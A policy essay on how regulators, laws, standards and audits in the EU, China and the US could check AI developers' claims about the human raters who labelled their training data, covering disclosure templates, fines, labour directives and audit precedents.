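The Code's form doesn't define "resources", but the word might include the people who gave the labels and the firms that supplied them. The recommended length is 300 words for an answer that also has to cover how the developer selected all its data and generated any synthetic data. In the form's sample description of a training process, a developer uses "a dataset of human preferences" to align its model with "human values", but the description doesn't include whose preferences they were.

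During the drafting of the Code, the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, pushed for more disclosure, proposing that developers document the full legal name of every organisation involved in annotating their data. With those names, an auditor would know which vendors' files to request. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, ODI welcomes the final version's wording on annotation but recommends adding information about the labour involved.

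The Code is more useful on record-keeping. Developers who sign it must keep old versions of their documentation until 10 years after they release the model, control the documentation's quality and protect it from unintended changes. These duties cover the form but not the vendor's task logs or identity checks, so an auditor in 2034 might find the developer's statement about annotation but no records to test it against.

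Feedback can appear in three places in the public summary. Labels that a developer commissioned from people belong under "other sources of data". A private dataset of preferences that it bought ready-made belongs with other third-party data, where the developer has to name the dataset only if it is publicly known. Feedback from AI models counts as synthetic data. This separation is helpful, but the template doesn't require developers to give the proportions, so one with a million human labels and nine million from models would tick the same boxes as one with the figures reversed.

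Developers also fill in a box for "demographic specificities of the training data" if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. A developer could describe its raters there, but it could also reasonably argue that the box concerns the people in the data, not the people who judged it.

### What developers have written

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this kind of work in two sentences. It says that OpenAI and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that "experienced professionals" helped to create data representing real-world knowledge work. It gives no headcount, countries, professions or vendor names. An auditor would have to ask how much experience counts as "experienced", and whether these people judged the model's answers or only wrote examples for it.

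Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the text and images used in training, but under "other sources" it mentions only physical texts that the company acquired. The preferences could have come from AI models or from datasets that Anthropic bought, so this isn't necessarily an omission. Still, the summary doesn't show whether Anthropic paid any raters for this model.

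According to the same summary, Anthropic may train on chats in which users report feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, and on data from employees' use of internal models. Neither these users nor these employees would appear in a vendor's payout file, which complicates any count of raters. A developer that claims to have raters in 30 countries should therefore state whether it counts its users.

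Many developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five by January 12, 2026, more than five months after the duty began. Their research group in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, has since found 80 for its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the group couldn't find one. Four of these are IBM's Granite models, although Wan and colleagues gave IBM the highest score in their Transparency Index. The list is preliminary and the Index measures different things, so the results don't conflict.

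The lab also grades the summaries. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+. Blankvoort and colleagues based the grades on 242 checks, some of which test whether the information is correct. Outsiders can catch contradictions and dead links this way, but they can't check a statement about raters against payroll records, so a top grade would show only that a developer had filled in the form well.

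### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under *Article 91*, it can request a developer's documentation or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission must state the purpose of the request, specify what it needs and set a deadline.

If a developer writes in its documentation that 4,000 raters in 30 countries judged the model's answers, the Commission could ask for the coded list of raters, the vendors' invoices and the task logs on the ground that it needs them to check whether the documentation is accurate. If the developer wrote only that it "used human annotators", it could object that the list is unnecessary because the Act doesn't require a headcount, so a vaguer answer is safer for the developer, as it is with system cards.

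The request also goes to the developer, not to its vendors. If the developer had no contractual right to inspect a subcontractor's payroll, it might truthfully reply that it doesn't have the records.

If the reply isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* describes access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is a connection through which software sends questions to a model. Neither a model's answers nor its code can reliably show who rated it, so to check a claim about raters, the experts would need the rater records that the Commission had requested under Article 91.

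Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Because negligence is enough, a developer that repeated its vendor's false headcount without checking it might be liable even if it believed the number.

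The fine depends on where the false statement appears, though. If the developer claimed 4,000 raters only on a product page, this part of the AI Act probably wouldn't apply until the developer repeated the number to the Commission or in a required document. The European Commission also says the AI Office will supervise the training-data summaries without checking whether specific content went into a model. The Office therefore wouldn't routinely test whether a given set of labels trained the model, which is one of the five links in the claim.

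Even a thorough investigation might tell the public little. The Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, and these articles give a union or customer no right to see the findings. The tracker cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish a summary, but that summary doesn't have to include the facts about raters that an auditor would need.

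### European labour law gets closer to the payroll

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise paid work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. Outlier's contributors in Spain would probably be covered, but not taskers in Kenya who use Spanish accounts.

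Such platforms must tell labour authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them and on what kind of contract. They must also provide average weekly hours and income for people who work regularly, and identify the intermediaries they use. A vendor would have to explain any difference between the headcount it gave an auditor and the one it gave labour authorities.

These totals are limited evidence for a developer's claim because they cover a whole platform, not one client or model, and give only average pay. The directive doesn't require platforms to publish them. Penalties for a false report will vary because each member state sets its own.

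The directive also bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's biometric data, but it lets them compare a worker's face with that worker's own earlier record. The unannounced face checks that could catch a rented account should therefore remain legal, if the vendor also complies with the GDPR.

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in principle covers raters outside Europe. It requires large companies to look for and address serious harm to people in their supply chains. The rights it protects include a living wage for employees and an adequate living income for the self-employed, so freelance raters aren't excluded. Amendments the EU adopted in 2026 limit the directive to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. These companies have until July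 2029 to comply.

Some of the largest developers will probably meet these thresholds. A regulator could then ask what a developer did to find out whether its raters earned a living income, and could fine it up to 3% of turnover for failing in its duties. But a company can comply with the directive by handling its risks properly, without determining how many raters it had or how many were women.

### China and the United States

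China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to write clear labelling rules, train the people who label, and check samples of their work for accuracy. During an inspection, developers must explain their labelling rules and the source, size and type of their training data. The authorities can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend a service.

A Chinese national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025. It adds detail on training and assessing annotators and on checking their work. The "T" means it is recommended, not compulsory. It is meant to keep errors and forbidden content out of models, so it doesn't require companies to publish their raters' demographics or pay. But a company that follows it should have a list of the people it trained and tested, which an auditor could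 compare with the payout file.

California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. One requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the "types of labels used". A developer could comply by writing "rankings of answers by people", without saying who those people were. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general rules against unfair business practices to enforce it.

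The other law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of the most powerful models. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It would not cover a lie about raters' wages, but it might cover a claim that 50 biologists had tested whether a model could help make a weapon, if those biologists did not exist.

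General laws against deception are more useful for claims about raters because they aren't limited to particular subjects. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The number of doctors who gave feedback on a health chatbot could easily affect those choices, but the average age of its raters probably wouldn't.

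The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. A developer that never checked its vendor's figures would struggle to meet this rule. The agency could compel companies to hand over the invoices and task logs. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order, and each violation of that order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000.

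The FTC's case against DoNotPay comes close to one about a false claim of expertise. The company advertised an AI "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had neither tested whether the chatbot performed like a human lawyer nor retained any lawyers. DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. The same reasoning would apply if a developer advertised a chatbot as "trained by lawyers" when students had trained it.

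Securities law protects investors. Its main anti-fraud rule forbids companies, private or listed, to make "any untrue statement of a material fact" when they sell securities. In April 2025, US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. The charges are allegations, but they show that prosecutors will treat the human labour behind an AI product as a material fact. A claim about raters would matter to investors if, for example, a developer cited exclusive access to thousands of specialists to justify a high valuation.

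Neither law requires an audit in advance. Someone has to suspect a false statement first. Raters are best placed to do that, but fear of breaching their non-disclosure agreements may keep them from speaking up.

### Standards that a developer can adopt

A developer could also volunteer for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work. Its controls cover where data come from, how the organisation prepares them and how it deals with suppliers, so an assessor could look at a labelling vendor. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that issue the certificates.

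Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and several other large technology companies have one. Like the survey industry's ISO certificate, this certificate covers procedures within a stated scope and doesn't confirm any particular claim about raters. An auditor would still have good reason to ask a certified developer for its supplier reviews and records of data sources.

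Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large developers, has published guidance specifically on data work. The guidance recommends paying all workers at least the local living wage, testing a task on a small scale first, writing clear instructions and giving workers a way to raise problems. Partnership on AI has also published a template for developers to disclose how they treat these workers. This is the only voluntary scheme here that is mainly about raters, and it would supply good criteria for an audit of pay. But Partnership on AI doesn't inspect anyone, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty.

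The most ambitious proposal comes from AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Written with co-authors from 27 other affiliations, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" at the leading developers and proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could "rule out the possibility of materially significant deception by the auditee", but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

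The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Raters aren't a subject of their own, but an auditor might come across them while checking a safety claim, for example if a developer stated that doctors had tested its model's medical answers. Raters' pay and nationality would be irrelevant to most such audits.

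But much of the method would transfer well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes and governance records, interview staff, and choose their own tests instead of approving those the company selected. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a March report on a developer's raters should lapse if the developer replaces its main vendor in June.

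As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published an independent audit of how many raters it uses, who they are, how they are selected or what they are paid. The closest thing is Fairwork's scores for platforms.

### When the law did require an audit

Two laws have already forced companies to hire outside auditors for automated systems or online services, and they turned out very differently.

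New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses software to screen applicants must obtain an independent bias audit within the year before it uses the software, publish a summary of the results and notify the applicants. The auditor compares how often the software favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers that break the law face fines starting at $500.

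Researchers led by Lucas Wright then searched for the results at 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that condition, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

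The city didn't resolve this uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them, so they have little reason to complain. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

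A law on raters could fail in the same way if it applied only to developers that "substantially" relied on human feedback. A developer that also used AI feedback could decide that its reliance on raters was no longer substantial and publish nothing. A better law would require every developer above a certain size to file a statement, even if only to say that it used no raters, so that an auditor could check any claim to an exemption.

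The EU's Digital Services Act avoids that problem by having the Commission name the companies it covers. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must submit to independent audits "at their own expense and at least once a year". The auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels, and the law entitles them to access all relevant data and premises. The companies must publish the reports, though they may remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

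These audits already cover claims that resemble a developer's claims about raters. The largest platforms must report how many people they assign to content moderation, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States", and describe those people's qualifications and language skills. Many moderators work for outsourcing firms, as many raters do. X's first report, from 2023, listed 2,294 moderators for the EU. An auditor checking that number has to settle the same questions as an auditor checking a count of raters, such as whether someone who works in both French and German counts once or twice.

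The precedent weakens the argument that nobody could audit an outsourced workforce, but it doesn't show that the audits are accurate. The law doesn't require auditors to contact a random sample of moderators, and an auditor who checked only spreadsheets could miss a vendor's ghost workers. The reports also don't have to cover moderators' pay, age or sex.

Large accounting firms did most of the first audits, and each platform chose and paid its own auditor. To limit conflicts of interest, the law bars auditors from having sold the platform related services in the previous year, working for it for more than 10 years in a row or accepting fees that depend on the result. But auditors still have an incentive to please the platforms that choose and pay them, and the same incentive led auditors in Gujarat to report false pollution readings. The rules for the overall opinion are stricter. One failed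 obligation makes it negative, and several platforms published negative opinions in the first round.

Fines for breaking the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or 1% for supplying incorrect or misleading information to the Commission. A platform that reports moderators it does not have therefore risks a larger fine than a New York employer that skips its audit.

### What developers would object to

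A list of a developer's vendors, prices and specialists could reveal trade secrets to its competitors. If a developer suddenly hired 200 kidney doctors, for example, a rival could guess what product it was planning. The European Commission accepted a version of this argument when it designed its template to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". In the United States, xAI sued California in December 2025 over the training-data law, arguing among other things that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets.

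The objection is much stronger against publication than against an audit. Companies already show their accountants secret contracts and payrolls. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, could receive the full report while the public gets a redacted version.

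A developer also can't claim that a fact is secret while advertising it. If it has announced 4,000 raters in 30 countries, the auditor can publicly confirm or reject those numbers without naming any vendors. The criteria, the number of raters checked and the conclusion shouldn't be redacted from the report, because without them a reader has no more evidence than before the audit.

Tracing raters need not cost much compared with the labels themselves. Suppose an auditor charges $100 an hour and spends three hours on each of 149 raters, for a total of $44,700. If raters produce 30 labels an hour and the vendor charges $30 an hour, a million labels cost about $1 million, so the tracing would add about 4.5%. For ten million labels it would add under 0.5%, because the sample hardly has to grow with the project. These figures are invented and exclude the work on records, which could cost more if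 the vendor's files are disorganized.

The burden would be heavier for a small developer that needs separate results for several vendors and countries. A law could exempt such developers from the audit as long as they don't advertise precise figures about their raters.

A list of raters is a security risk if it leaks. Someone who knew which 20 people produce most of a developer's labels could bribe them to favour certain answers, or impersonate the auditor to extract confidential material. This is a serious objection to copying the list onto an accounting firm's laptops, but a weak one if the auditor works with coded lists on the developer's or vendor's own computers and takes away only the results. An audit of raters also doesn't require access to the finished model's weights, the files whose theft developers fear most.

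Developers may also object that an audit would invade their raters' privacy, and the GDPR does limit what an auditor may see. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold totals, or to forbid a rater who wants to talk to an auditor from doing so. The objection would also be less credible from a developer whose vendor records raters' keystrokes. Letting raters' representatives help design the checks would show whether raters share the concern.

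### How a requirement could come about

The European Commission could require more information about raters without a new law. Article 53 of the EU AI Act lets it amend Annex XI through a delegated act, a regulation that the Commission writes itself and that Parliament or the member states can block. The amendment has to respond to "evolving technological developments", and developers would probably argue that the nationality of raters isn't one. The growing use of AI feedback fits that condition better. It would justify requiring developers to report the number of human and model labels at each stage of training, and perhaps the legal name of every labelling vendor.

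The public template is easier to change, since the Commission has said it will review it in light of experience. It covers the content used for training, so a question about the number of human labels would fit it better than one about the labelers' wages. Either way, developers would only have to disclose more. The EU would almost certainly need new legislation to make them hire auditors, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms and search engines.

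Customers could require such an audit sooner than regulators could. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include auditing requirements when they buy AI, especially for fields such as health and defence. A health ministry that wanted an assistant "trained with feedback from 260 doctors" could make an independent report on that claim a condition of the contract. The ministry would define who counts as a doctor, choose the auditor, and reserve the right to inspect vendors' records. If the report proved false, the ministry could demand its money back without waiting for a regulator.

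No single kind of firm is well prepared to write that report. Accountants know how to test invoices and payments, but few have traced labels into a training run. AI evaluators know how to trace the labels but have rarely tested invoices and payments, and neither group has much practice in interviewing frightened freelancers in Nairobi or Manila. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the expertise subcontract or form a consortium. For claims about raters, an accounting firm could sign the report and hire data engineers and labour researchers for the parts it can't do itself. It would have to name them and describe their work, so that readers know who spoke to the raters.
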